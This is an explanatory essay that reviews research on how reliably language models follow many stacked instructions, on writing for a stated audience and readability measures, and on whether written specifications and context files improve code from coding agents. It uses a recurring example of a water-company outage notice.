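If a model meets each of 20 requirements 95% of the time, and misses are independent, it meets all 20 in about 36% of outputs (0.95²⁰). Outputs miss one requirement on average, and nearly two thirds miss at least one. To meet all 20 in 90% of outputs, the model would have to meet each one about 99.5% of the time.

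One requirement that a model often misses can greatly lower its chance of meeting them all. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) lists how often GPT-4o followed instructions given one at a time. It avoided forbidden words 95% of the time, but kept to a paragraph count 87% of the time, a character count 81% and a sentence count 73%. Multiplying these rates gives an estimated 49% chance of following all four instructions together. Increasing the sentence-count rate alone to 95% would raise the estimate to about 64%.

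The formula treats failures as independent, which is only an approximation. If each of twenty requirements is met in 95% of outputs, the share of outputs that meet all twenty can be anywhere from 0% to 95%. It is 95% if the failures always fall on the same outputs, and 0% if they never coincide, because each requirement then fails on a different 5% of outputs.

Vasileva found that actual failures on different constraints were close to independent. The correlation between two constraints failing averaged 0.067, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they always fail together. The main exceptions were constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For instance, a model that writes six sentences instead of five can also fail a requirement that the sentences' first letters spell a given word.

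Multiplying averages taken over different models is also risky. When given eight constraints, the 15 models Vasileva tested met each one 40.7% of the time on average. Raising that figure to the eighth power gives less than 0.1%, but the models met all eight constraints 5.7% of the time. Much of the difference probably comes from mixing strong models, which sometimes met all eight, with weak ones that almost never did.

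The chance that a model follows each rule also falls as the list grows, which is a bigger problem for prediction. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) had five models write a short essay under 10 to 160 rules. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 93.8% of essays with 10 rules. If each rule had stayed equally reliable, about 77% of essays with 40 rules would have been perfect (0.938⁴), but only 23.8% were. These results imply that reliability per rule fell from about 99.4% to 96.5%. It fell even though the average rule became easier, since the five hardest rules were in every prompt and the extra ones only required or banned particular words.

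Retrying a prompt has limited benefit. When Vasileva gave three models five attempts at each prompt, their results improved by only about two fifths as much as expected from five independent attempts, because the models tended to repeat the same failure. Having a model check and revise its own answer let it handle only one or two more constraints, and telling it to plan first made no consistent difference.

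### Requirements that conflict

Some requirements are impossible to meet together, like the six languages on one postcard. Others can be met together, but each makes the others harder to meet. In a notice of at most 120 words, for example, each extra instruction to residents leaves less room for the rest.

Yang and colleagues found that 11.4% of requirement pairs conflicted, meaning that stating one requirement lowered success on the other by more than 5%. For example, the requirement that near-beginners be able to follow a code explanation conflicted with requirements to describe the code's error handling and the libraries it depends on, with success dropping by up to 41.1%. Each requirement is good advice, so people could easily include them all without noticing a problem.

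Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, separated logical impossibilities from this kind of competition. They tested all 231 pairs of 22 instructions, 15 of which were logically impossible. They report that about 12% of the other 216 pairs failed together significantly more often than the two instructions' separate success rates would predict. (Their 95% confidence interval runs from 4.6% to 11.6%, so the true share is probably somewhat lower.) For example, the model they tested never gave exactly five bullet points and a section on assumptions in the same response, though it is possible to do both.

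The instruction to output JSON, a strict data format that other programs can read, caused the most conflicts and was incompatible with nine other instructions. In one prompt with eight instructions, GPT-5-mini produced valid JSON, which broke four of the others, including one for a heading and one for all-lowercase text. So it helps to settle the overall form of an output before adding smaller requirements, since the form can rule out several of them.

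Anand and Chattaraj also report that success per instruction fell from about 96% with one instruction to 60% with 20 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and to 20% for GPT-5-mini. Those figures overstate the models' weakness because the researchers picked instructions at random without checking that they were compatible. A random 20 of their 22 instructions would contain about 12 of the 15 impossible pairs on average, so no model could have scored 100%.

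A model given contradictory constraints has to violate at least one of them, and its response may not mention the conflict. In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models requests with contradictory constraints, such as an email that must have exactly five sentences and also at least ten. When the researchers asked directly whether a request contained a conflict, most of the commercial models detected it well. But when the researchers made requests containing one or two conflicts without asking about them, GPT-4o answered without mentioning the conflicts 97.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the group, pointed out the conflict 45% of the time, usually by asking what the user wanted.

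This suggests asking the model whether the requirements conflict before asking it to do the work, which takes little effort. The model's answer can still be wrong. An older Claude model scored 92.7% on conflicts between two constraints of the same type, such as two lengths, but 74.6% on conflicts between different types, such as a required phrase and a required tone.

If a person doesn't say which requirement takes priority, that choice is left to the model. Vasileva's tests included pairs of requirements that can't both be met, such as avoiding the letter "e" while using the word "telephone". In conflicts of this kind, the models included the required word 73% of the time and never avoided the banned letter. Most people may want that, but a water company might well care more about obeying a ban than about including a required word.

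A model can also help organize the instructions. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 group overlapping instructions and add a note on priority wherever two conflicted. With 8 to 20 instructions, the rewritten prompt raised GPT-5-mini's success rate by 11 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 3.3, but made no reliable difference to Sonnet's own. The gains for the weaker models were partial because some pairs of instructions can't both be followed, even with a note on priority.

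### How many instructions can current models follow?

The best-known measurement in 2025 was IFScale, from *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025). It tested 20 models on writing a business report that contained up to 500 particular words, each given as a separate instruction. When given all 500, the best model included 68% of them. By 2026, people in the industry were repeating a rule of thumb that models have trouble with more than 150 to 200 instructions.

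That rule is out of date for lists of words. Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test in May 2026. Its *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports that three of the original models performed about as they had in 2025, which suggests that the first results were sound. Newer models included all 500 words, so Arize lengthened the list to find their limits. GPT-5.5 still included about 99% of the words at 5,000, apart from one dip, while Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at that length and DeepSeek V4 Pro omitted nearly half at 2,000.

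Two other measurements from the same summer look far less impressive:

| | Instructions | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaroslawicz and colleagues, July 2025 | Include a given word | Share of words included | Best of 20 models: 68% at 500 |
| Arize, May 2026 | Include a given word | Share of words included | GPT-5.5: about 99% at 5,000 |
| Eliav, July 2026 | Include or avoid words, plus five rules on length, paragraphs, punctuation, opening and ending | Every rule followed | Claude Sonnet 5: 94% at 10, 24% at 40, 0% at 80 |
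| Vasileva, August 2026 | 36 kinds, including exact counts and word puzzles | Every constraint met | GPT-5.5: below 50% at 7 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the scoring. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 required words is missing about 50, so it would fail under Eliav's or Vasileva's rule. Even with 80 words, a model that includes each one 99% of the time would include all of them only about 45% of the time.

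The instructions differ too. A long report has room for thousands of ordinary business words, and a model can place them one after another. Eliav's models had to fit the required words into a short essay of a set length, which itself gets harder as the list grows. Vasileva used deliberately awkward constraints, such as a sentence that correctly states its own word count. The models passed only 71% of prompts with a single constraint, so these results are probably pessimistic for everyday requests.

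Some of the failures Vasileva reported also came from limits on how much text a model could produce, including its reasoning. Raising the limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens moved Claude Opus 4.7 from tenth place to second. Even with the higher limit, it met all the constraints less than half the time once there were six.

*Instruction Capacity* (2026) proposes reporting such limits more clearly, as the number of rules a model can follow at a stated level of reliability. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could follow 37 or 38 word-replacement rules at 95% reliability, but only about half as many when every word in the text needed replacing. These figures are dated, but they show why a claim like "this model can follow 40 instructions" means little without the reliability and the task.

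So the older limits on including words no longer hold for the best models. Yang and colleagues found a drop to 85% with 19 requirements in GPT-4o, but this may not apply to today's models either. They report that their findings held for a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but that model also has successors. In the 2026 results, each added requirement still makes the others slightly less reliable, and the chance of meeting all of them falls much faster. Jaroslawicz and colleagues also found that models favoured instructions near the start of the list. Vasileva shuffled the order and found almost no effect, but used at most 12 constraints.

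Layout seems to matter less than people think. Eliav presented the same rules in a Markdown list, plain text, prose and a table, and no format was reliably best. But Gemini 3.5 Flash did much worse with prose and tables once there were 40 or more rules.

These limits matter in ordinary use. The instructions for AI agents in *AGENTIF* (2025) average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints, and the models of the time rarely followed the very long ones perfectly. The paper recommends splitting a large job into smaller ones with shorter instructions. The water company could use one request to write the English notice and a second to translate it.

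### Stating what the model would otherwise miss

If a model meets some requirements anyway, and each one added to the prompt makes the rest less reliable, it makes sense to state mainly the ones it would miss. Yang and colleagues built a program to find them. It treats each requirement as a switch, which is 1 if the prompt states it and 0 if not, and looks for the setting r that gives the highest score f:

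r* = arg max f(r), where r ∈ {0, 1}ⁿ

The score is the average success rate over all the requirements, whether or not the prompt states them. With 19 switches there are 524,288 possible prompts, far too many to test, so the program tries nine, using Bayesian optimisation to choose promising combinations based on the results so far. The program dropped slightly more than half of the requirements overall, and 77% of the format requirements.

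A second program, COPRO-R, has a language model keep rewriting the prompt, guided by the same scores. It tends to merge related requirements and put them in a more logical order.

The paper's headline 4.8% gain is the average of 5.8% for COPRO-R and 3.8% for the switch method. Its other headline figure, prompts that are 43% shorter, doesn't apply to both methods, because only the switch method made prompts consistently and substantially shorter. The switch method's improvement came mostly from product descriptions, where success rose from 83.5% to 92.2%. Success rose from 80.3% to 81.0% for travel advice and from 75.4% to 77.3% for code explanations.

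The programs ran on Llama 3.3 70B, which the researchers chose because it was weaker at following instructions, so a newer model may gain less. On the code task, they also gave an ordinary optimiser, without the requirement-by-requirement scores, the same budget as COPRO-R. That optimiser took 2.8 times as long, but its result was within 0.2% of COPRO-R's. The most useful finding may be that half of a model's instructions can be removed without making it perform worse on average, if the right half is chosen.

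Another experiment supports leaving some requirements out. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) retested models on maths, question-answering and coding tasks they had already solved, with five constraints added to each task. Each constraint described a feature of the model's own successful answer, such as its method or length. With these constraints, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 91.4% of its tasks again, and models with 32 to 72 billion parameters solved 65% to 82%.

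Part of that loss would have happened anyway, because a model that solves a problem once doesn't always solve it again. On maths, the researchers also tested equally long prompts without added constraints. Six models scored 3 to 8 percentage points lower with the constraints than with these prompts. A feature of one answer also isn't necessarily a default. A model that wrote 143 words once may have difficulty writing exactly 143 again. So the experiment is better evidence against adding pointless constraints than against stating a default that matters.

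Adding requirements can help when they address failures that people have seen. Patwardhan and colleagues noticed that GPT-5 often produced badly formatted files, so they wrote a long list of formatting rules and checks. This eliminated the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs and cut the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors from 86% to 64%. Experts also preferred GPT-5's work 5 percentage points more often.

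A requirement left out of the prompt still needs checking, since the next model may not meet it. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping the full list of requirements separately and testing all of them whenever the prompt or model changes. If the output stops meeting an unstated requirement, that requirement can be added to the prompt. For a one-off request, this is more work than it's worth, and a person who knows that a requirement matters may as well state it.

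The hardest part is finding the requirements that nobody has thought of. Suppose someone discovers them by reading outputs and noticing mistakes. To have probability P of catching a particular one, they need to read N outputs:

N = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − a·b·c)

The number of outputs a reader must check to find a missing requirement depends on how often the requirement applies, how often the model then breaks it, and how often the reader notices. If the requirement applies to a fifth of outputs, the model breaks it half the time and the reader always notices, the reader must check 29 outputs for a 95% chance of finding it. If it applies to only one output in 50, as a rule about closures that run past midnight might, the reader must check 299, with the other rates unchanged. The water company would do better to think about unusual closures in advance and write down what residents would need to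 know.

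## What does naming the audience do to a text?

Thinking about who will read a text can reveal requirements that nobody has written down. In *Writing as Problem Solving*, Hayes and Flower (1980) analysed what writers said aloud as they worked. In one remark they quote, a writer turns the readers' age into a rule for editing: "For 10-year-olds, we better keep this simple."

That rule is still vague, because people can disagree about what counts as simple. Writers get more definite constraints by asking what readers already know, which words they use, what they have to decide or do, and where they will read the text. A writing textbook from Macmillan uses the example of a drug that prevents infections from intravenous feeding tubes. An article about the drug for nurses needs little on how the tubes work, while a pamphlet for patients needs far more background and has to define technical terms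 or avoid them.

Suppose the main that the water company is closing on Tuesday also supplies a hospital. The employee now has to write two notices, one for residents and one for the engineers who run the hospital's water system.

| | Residents | Hospital engineers |
|---|---|---|
| What they know | Their own street, but not which main serves it. Identify the area by street and house number. | The site's pipes, tanks and usual demand. Name the main and the valve, and skip the basics. |
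| Which words they use | "Taps" and "water off". Avoid "main", "isolate" and "supply interruption". | "Isolate", "flush" and "pressure". Use these terms, and give pressures in bar. |
| What they must decide or do | Store some water before 9:00. Give one instruction that needs no special equipment. | Decide whether the tanks will last and whether to move dialysis sessions. State the longest the closure could run and whether the company can send a tanker. |
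| Where they read it | On the doormat, then on the fridge. Use one side of paper, with the day and hours in large type. | In an email, then on a phone in the plant room. Put the hours and the valve number in the first lines. |

Some constraints in the residents' brief are wrong for the engineers. It bans every phone number except the helpline, but an engineer whose tanks are running low needs the control room's number. It also bans mentioning any reason for the work, though the engineers would want to know if the work could stir up sediment that blocks their filters. If the employee reuses the old brief and changes only the word "residents", the model has to follow rules meant for residents.

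Naming hospital engineers as the audience may be enough to get a model to use technical terms, but the company has to supply the valve number and the longest possible closure.

### Real readers and imagined ones

In 1984, the composition researchers Lisa Ede and Andrea Lunsford distinguished the "audience addressed" from the "audience invoked". *A Brief History of Audience* quotes their definitions. The first view emphasises "the concrete reality of the writer's audience" and assumes that writers can and must find out what their readers believe and expect. The second view treats the audience as "a construction of the writer", who uses cues in the text to show readers which role to play. This view draws on Walter Ong, who argued in 1975 that writers have to invent their readers because, unlike speakers, they have nobody in front of them. Ede and Lunsford conceded that the division was somewhat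 artificial.

The water notice has both kinds of audience. The residents are real people, and the company could ask them what confused them last time. But a notice that begins "As you know, the Mill Road main is due for relining" invokes an insider who has followed the company's plans. Jory's textbook chapter *Audience* suggests identifying the roles a text creates for its readers, such as expert or novice, and where in the text it creates them.

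A model given only a label, such as "for beginners", can't observe the actual readers, so it has to construct a picture of them from patterns in its training data. An employee who answered the phones during the last closure can add to the prompt that several callers thought "off from 9:00" meant 9:00 in the evening.

Demographic details are a weaker substitute. *A Brief History of Audience* warns that people are more complex than a survey reveals, and that assumptions about them easily turn into stereotypes. If the brief mentions that some residents are elderly, it is sensible to use large type but not to address them like small children. The essay also reports Barbara Tomlinson's objection to Ong that real readers can refuse the role a text gives them. For example, a retired plumber may stop reading a notice that explains what a stopcock is.

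### Can people tell who an explanation is for?

*ELI-WHY* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested how well GPT-4 adapts to a stated level of education. The researchers had it answer "why" questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall, for adults who had finished elementary school, high school or graduate school. They used the June 2023 version, which is now several generations old. Their prompts banned greetings and ornamental words because GPT-4 tended to add phrases like "playing in the park" to the elementary-school answers, and they wanted it to change the content instead.

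In the first of two human studies, participants took the role of a teacher. Each saw a question with one explanation and, without knowing its intended level, chose the level it suited. Three people rated each explanation, and the majority decided. Across 400 questions, the chosen level matched the intended one about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among three levels. Participants placed most explanations at high-school level and mistook a few elementary ones for graduate-level text.

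Joshi and colleagues ran the same test on explanations from the web for 40 of the benchmark's questions, and 79% matched. They describe these as the work of lay people, but they collected the explanations themselves and were lay only in the sense that they weren't experts in the subjects. They took elementary explanations from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and graduate ones from journals and research papers. Two of them searched independently and then agreed on the best candidate. The 79% therefore reflects how well careful people can find texts already written for roughly the right readers. An ordinary person writing from scratch might do worse.

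In the second study, adults with an elementary, high-school or graduate education acted as learners. The graduates had studied either physics or psychology. An explanation counted as informative if it introduced a concept that was new to the reader and connected it to something the reader already knew. Participants started with an explanation at a random level. If they learned nothing new, they got the next harder one, and if the new idea didn't connect with anything they knew, they got the next easier one. Five people from each background answered each of 40 questions.

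This was a generous test for GPT-4, because the researchers used only explanations that the first study's participants had placed at the right level. The web explanations were still informative about 20% more often than GPT-4's, in relative terms. The physicists had the worst results with GPT-4, finding an informative explanation at their own level for only 19% of questions. This may be partly because the researchers had removed specialised questions, and physicists have little left to learn about general ones such as why the sky is blue.

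Measurements of the text help explain the mismatches. GPT-4's explanations averaged 4.6 sentences in the elementary version and 8.5 in the graduate version, but average sentence length rose only from 18.4 words to 20.0. The label therefore affected the length of the explanations more than the structure of their sentences. The share of words outside the 2,000 most common in English rose from 43% to 55%. When the prompt gave no level, the reading difficulty was between that of the high-school and graduate versions, which is too hard for many people who receive a water notice.

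The topic also affected the level of the explanation. Explanations meant for high-school or graduate readers that raters thought suited elementary readers were more likely to answer questions like those on the "Explain Like I'm Five" forum. Joshi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had learned to associate such questions with simple answers. If so, a prompt about a household subject like taps could produce a childish text even when it names engineers as the audience.

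### What a reading-level formula measures

Researchers often check whether a text suits its audience with a readability formula. The Flesch–Kincaid grade level is among the most common:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The result corresponds roughly to a year of US schooling. Here are two versions of a sentence from the notice:

- "The water supply to your property will be temporarily interrupted on Tuesday." This has 12 words and 24 syllables, so the grade is 0.39 × 12 + 11.8 × 2 − 15.59 = 12.7.
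- "Your taps will not work on Tuesday." This has 7 words and 8 syllables, so the grade is 0.39 × 7 + 11.8 × 1.14 − 15.59 = 0.6.

The formula correctly rates the second version as easier to read. But "Your taps will still work on Tuesday" also scores 0.6, and people who relied on that sentence would be unprepared when the water went off. Residents need to know the hours, but adding them would lengthen the sentence and raise its grade level.

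The formula can't detect jargon made of short words either. "Bleed the lines and check the head" scores −1.1, below the first year of school. An engineer would know it means letting the air out of the pipes and checking the water pressure, but most residents wouldn't. Some formulas, such as Dale–Chall, count words that aren't on a list of familiar ones. That helps with "calorifier" but not necessarily with "head", an ordinary word used in an unusual sense.

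A text can also use short words and sentences and still be about something its readers can't follow. *Classroom AI* (Oh, Whang and colleagues, 2026) trained six versions of GPT-4o mini, each for a different level, from the first years of elementary school to adulthood. On a measure that combined seven readability formulas, these versions hit the intended level 35.64 percentage points more often than prompting did. This comparison favours the trained versions, because the same measure had selected their training texts, but people also put the six versions in nearly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.76, where 1 is a perfect match). They were adults, mostly university students, so the survey doesn't show what children would understand. One wrote that the model had explained a computing term clearly, but that young children would "struggle with the concept itself".

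Simplifying can also remove information that readers need. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *REPQA*, trained small models to answer patients' questions at about a grade 6 reading level with few medical terms. To check the content, they had another model answer a multiple-choice question using the response as its source. On questions that asked for advice, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy was 73% when it was only prompted for simple language, and 65% after their strongest training method. One simplified answer about cholesterol drugs still named statins but merged the other kinds into one vague sentence.

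### How newer models adapt

Qiu and colleagues also gave 25 models, all from 2025 or earlier, explicit targets of a Flesch–Kincaid grade of 6 and no medical jargon. Of the 12 commercial models, 10 wrote below grade 6 on average in all four categories of question. Qiu and colleagues rightly count that as missing the target, but it would satisfy a health service that wants text "no harder than grade 6", so it matters whether the prompt states a target or a ceiling. Medical terms still made up between about 1% and 6% of every model's words. Some were probably unavoidable, since it is hard to explain high cholesterol without mentioning cholesterol.

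Four downloadable models were also asked to write at grade levels 6, 9, 12 and 15. Their texts got harder to read as the target level rose, but fell short of the target, and the gap was larger at the higher levels.

Patient descriptions produced a similar pattern. In *The Biased Oracle*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 write what a doctor would say when giving a diagnosis. The prompts specified the patient's age, gender, region and education, but no reading level. The average reading grade of Claude's text rose from 6.8 for patients with a high-school diploma or less to 12.1 for those with a medical degree, and GPT-4o's rose from 8.3 to 11.2. Across five readability formulas, both models mostly wrote at grades 9 to 13, above the sixth to eighth grade that health organisations commonly recommend.

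Education may not account for the whole difference, because all the children in the study belonged to the lowest education group and both models wrote more simply for children.

The patient's education also affected the tone. When GPT-4o and Claude rated how far each speech shared in the patient's feelings, speeches to patients with a medical degree scored lower than speeches to those with a high-school education. The two raters often disagreed, so this is only suggestive. A surgeon who has just learned they have pancreatic cancer needs fewer definitions than other patients but probably just as much comfort, and nothing in the prompts called for less warmth. A label can bring in defaults unrelated to why the person included it.

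Panigrahi and August (June 2026) tested a later generation of models in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*. Each model rewrote an expert's answer to each of 98 scientific questions in five versions of increasing complexity, for a college student, a junior PhD student, a senior PhD student, a postdoctoral researcher and a senior researcher. The researchers measured jargon as the share of words not on the Dale–Chall list, and counted how often that share rose at all four steps. They then repeated the test with audience labels further apart, from a child to an expert.

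| | Jargon rose at every step, college student to senior researcher | Jargon rose at every step, child to expert | Length rose at every step, college student to senior researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5 mini | 13% | 27% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33% | 60% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking | 46% | 80% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% | 47% | 99% |

Strict scoring partly explains the low figures, as it does with long lists of instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking got between 77% and 99% of the individual steps right. If each step were a coin toss, all four would go the right way only about 6% of the time, so GPT-5.1's 51% for the amount of information is well above chance, although Panigrahi and August call it "close to chance level".

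The models had the most trouble with the closest labels. All five nearly always added jargon when the reader changed from a college student to a junior PhD student. When the reader changed from a postdoctoral to a senior researcher, GPT-5.1 added it for only 28% of questions. A human writer might not do much better there, since the two readers know similar things. Of the sixteen people who had tried an early version of this system with a complexity slider, six said neighbouring levels felt much the same.

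As with GPT-4 in 2023, the label's most reliable effect was on length. Someone who adds "for beginners" and gets a shorter text may assume it is also plainer, so the wording is worth checking too. All these models have successors, which may separate the levels better.

### A label, a description or a constraint?

The employee could tell the model about the residents in three ways:

- A label: "Write for the general public."
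- A description of what they know: "Readers know their street but not how the pipes run. Some are learning English and know everyday words like 'tap' and 'kettle'. During the last closure, several thought '9:00' meant the evening."
- Checkable constraints: "Use no sentence longer than 12 words. Do not use 'main', 'supply' or 'interruption'. Write 'in the morning' after '9:00'."

A label is quick to write and affects many features of the text at once, but people disagree about which texts fit it. A constraint is easy to check and can go straight into a rubric, a list of separately scored criteria. But it covers only what the employee thought of, and each added constraint makes the model slightly less likely to follow the others. A description gives the model reasons, so it may help with matters that no constraint covers. For example, if the description mentions the confusion over 9:00, the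 model might write "lunchtime" next to 13:00 without being told to.

The experiments test parts of this comparison. Joshi and colleagues compared labels with no label, and with texts from the web. Panigrahi and August found that distant labels worked better than close ones. Oh and colleagues compared prompting with extra training. To produce the training texts, they combined a label with constraints. They asked for words that pupils of a certain grade would know and set a maximum sentence length of between 4 and 20 words. They then sorted the results by measured difficulty, not by the grade in the prompt.

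Two of the studies used the same models, which allows a rough comparison between describing the reader and setting a numerical target. GPT-4o wrote at grade 8.3 for patients with a high-school education or less, and at grades 4.3 to 5.6 when the prompt set a target of grade 6. Claude 3.7 showed the opposite pattern, writing at grade 6.8 for those patients and at grades 7.7 to 9.4 with the target. The difference may come from the task, since one study involved speeches about a diagnosis and the other involved answers to health questions. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that a number always controls reading level better than a description.

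None of these studies compares the three approaches on the same task. Yao and colleagues come closest to testing a description, but a degree is only a rough sign of what a patient knows about a disease. The studies also mostly measure the text. Only the second study by Joshi and colleagues had readers from the intended groups judge whether an explanation worked for them, and those readers didn't have to use the information.

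The water company could run the missing comparison on a small scale. It would give one model the same facts with each of the three versions above, show the resulting notices to residents who hadn't seen the brief, and ask them when the water goes off and what they would do before then.

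## Do written specifications improve generated code?

One reason to write down in advance what a program should do is that most people can't judge a program by reading its code, whereas residents can read a notice and say what confused them. Even a programmer reading the code may not notice that a rule is missing.

A coding agent is a model that reads, writes and runs code over many steps with little supervision. People direct these agents in two main ways. In vibe coding, a person describes an outcome in a chat, runs the result, and asks for corrections until it seems to work. In spec-driven development, the person and the agent first agree on a written specification. The agent then drafts a plan, splits it into tasks, and writes the code.

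Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* that in vibe coding the requirements disappear with the chat, so colleagues can't review them and the next agent can't read them. Tools such as GitHub's Spec Kit, Amazon's Kiro and OpenSpec provide templates for written specifications. In July 2026 the researchers found 470,795 specification files in 73,030 public GitHub repositories (project folders that keep a history of every change). Developers had added 92% of the files that year. The count is somewhat inflated because one account that generates apps owns 13,749 of the repositories.

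### An edge case in the address function

The water company's one-line request might be "Write a function that picks the addresses to notify when we close some pipes." A short specification would be:

> The purpose is to find the homes that will have no running water during a closure, so that the mailing program can send each one a notice.
>
> 1. Return each address once if all its supply pipes are closed.
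> 2. Leave out any address that still has an open supply pipe.
> 3. If the table records no supply pipe for an address, put it on a separate list for a person to check.
> 4. Use only Python and its standard library, and do not change the address table.
>
> The checks are that the function returns the 23 listed addresses for the test map, returns nothing when no pipes are closed, and leaves out Mill Court, which has one closed pipe and one open one.

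The plan might be to compare each address's pipes with the closed ones. The tasks might be to write the checks, write the function and connect it to the mailing program.

The edge case is Mill Court, a block of flats with two supply pipes. An agent given only the one-line request may select every address with a closed pipe, in which case the tenants of Mill Court will fill their saucepans unnecessarily. The company's earlier brief, which asked for "every home supplied through the closed pipes", is also unclear about whether to include homes that have a second, open pipe.

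Correcting this can introduce another mistake. The natural fix in Python is to use `all()` to test whether all of an address's pipes are closed. But `all()` returns True for an empty list, so an address with no recorded pipe would count as cut off, even on a day with no closures. The 23-address check won't reveal this problem if every address on the test map has a recorded pipe, but Requirement 3 deals with it.

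### Do projects with better specifications have fewer bugs?

In *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026) scored the specifications, plans and tasks in 114 public repositories. They gave each repository 0 to 3 points on each of ten dimensions, including whether the requirements were unambiguous, complete, verifiable and consistent with the plan. One repository earned credit for asking for results "within 5 seconds for networks up to 500 devices" rather than just fast results.

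The researchers then divided the repositories into three bands by total score. They could analyse the history of 109 repositories and the code of 100. These are the medians:

| | Bottom band (18 points or fewer) | Middle band | Top band (23 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes as a share of commits (recorded changes) | 20.4% | 20.0% | 11.8% |
| Bugs per 1,000 lines | 0.248 | 0.278 | 0.235 |
| Security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines | 0.178 | 0.274 | 0.092 |
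| Contributors | 3 | 5.5 | 12.5 |

The top band spent a much smaller share of its commits on fixing bugs, but its code didn't clearly contain fewer of them. SonarQube, a program that scans code for patterns that usually indicate errors, found a 5% difference in bugs between the top and bottom bands, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). Across the full range of scores, repositories with better specifications had slightly fewer bugs (rank correlation −0.18). The reverse was true of vulnerabilities, where the bands differed by more than chance would explain but the correlation across all scores could have been chance. The middle band had the most bugs and the most vulnerabilities, which doesn't fit the idea that better specifications steadily prevent errors.

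Team size alone could produce these associations. A project with a dozen contributors needs written specifications to coordinate them. It also has more people to review code, and it has often existed long enough to build a good set of tests. Its bug-fix share could then be low even if the agents never opened the specification. Claudino and colleagues didn't control for team size, project age or programming language. They treat the associations as exploratory and note that projects with more contributors may invest more in specifications.

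The bug-fix measure depends on how teams label their work, because the researchers counted commits whose messages began with words such as "fix" or "hotfix". Writing specifications can also lower the share of commits that are fixes without preventing any bugs, because saving a specification is a commit too. A project with 20.4 fixes per 100 commits would have to add 73 commits of documents for every 100 existing commits to bring its share down to 11.8%. Few projects would add that many, so this probably explains only part of the difference.

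The researchers also asked 15 practitioners about 40 practices for writing specifications, and a majority endorsed each one. One practitioner's team writes "must" instead of "should" because an agent may treat "should" as optional. But none of the 15 tried the framework on their own projects as part of the study.

### What if the agent writes the specification itself?

An experiment can avoid the problem of team size by giving the same job to an agent with and without the extra documents. Taghavi and Bhavani (2026) did this in *Spec Kit Agents* for 32 features in five repositories, using the model MiniMax-M2.5. The agent either coded directly or followed a full workflow, in which it first wrote a specification, a plan and a task list. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the results from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.46 for direct coding and 3.51 for the full workflow. Completed runs took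 about 14 minutes for direct coding and 24 minutes for the full workflow, although the full workflow also had a higher time limit.

In both conditions the agent started from the same short request, and the system approved its plans automatically. Nobody could add information the agent lacked, such as the detail about Mill Court, so the extra documents contained only what the agent could have worked out anyway.

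Taghavi and Bhavani got a higher score, 3.66, by adding automatic checks of each document against the repository. But in a blind comparison covering six tasks, people preferred the version without the checks 19 times and the version with them 8 times, with 33 ties.

When people do take part, some of the benefit may come from their own thinking. Most of the 21 practitioners whom Agarwal and colleagues interviewed found agents more reliable with specifications, but they couldn't separate this from the effect of models improving over the same period. Some said that correcting an agent's draft showed them what they hadn't yet decided. To measure this effect, the researchers suggest giving agents the same tasks with a specification, without one, and with one that the developer writes but doesn't show the agent. If agents did as well in the third condition as in the first, writing the specification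 would matter more than giving it to the agent.

### Do context files help?

A specification covers one piece of work, whereas a context file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, contains instructions that an agent loads at the start of every session. It usually describes how the project is organised, how to run its tests and what conventions to follow. More than 60,000 public repositories have one.

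Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four agents in February 2026 on two sets of tasks. The first set was 300 bug reports from SWE-bench, a standard benchmark built from popular projects, and the second was 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known repositories whose developers had written context files. On the second set, the agents solved an average of 59.6% of tasks with no context file, 62.0% with the developers' file and 57.8% with a model-generated file. Neither kind of file made a statistically significant difference. The generated files raised the cost of a task by 20% on the first set and 23% on the second, and the developers' files raised it by about 19%.

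The agents took the files into account. They ran more tests, searched more of the code and used the tools the files mentioned, which made them cost more to run. But a description of the project's layout didn't help them reach the relevant files sooner.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, July 2026) compared agents given no context, the full context file in every prompt, or a set of topic pages they could look up. Claude Code passed 53% of its runs without context and 56% with either form of context. Codex, OpenAI's agent, passed 59% without context, 57% with the full file and 53% with the topic pages.

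This experiment used only 15 tasks for one agent and 17 for the other, so it could have missed a substantial benefit. Khatri calculates that it would have detected a 30-point improvement only 57% of the time. The near misses, which Khatri inspected, are more informative. In one, the agent built a complete optimisation step but introduced a bug. In another, the agent learned the relevant rule from the code but applied it wrongly. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked implementation skill, not knowledge of the repository.

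In one of these cases, the change was supposed to renew login tokens before they expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after a failure. Khatri counts this as a poor design choice, but it could equally be a missing requirement if the task description didn't ask for early renewal. A specification of that particular change could have supplied the requirement, but a general guide to the project wouldn't have.

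### Faster work, but not more correct work

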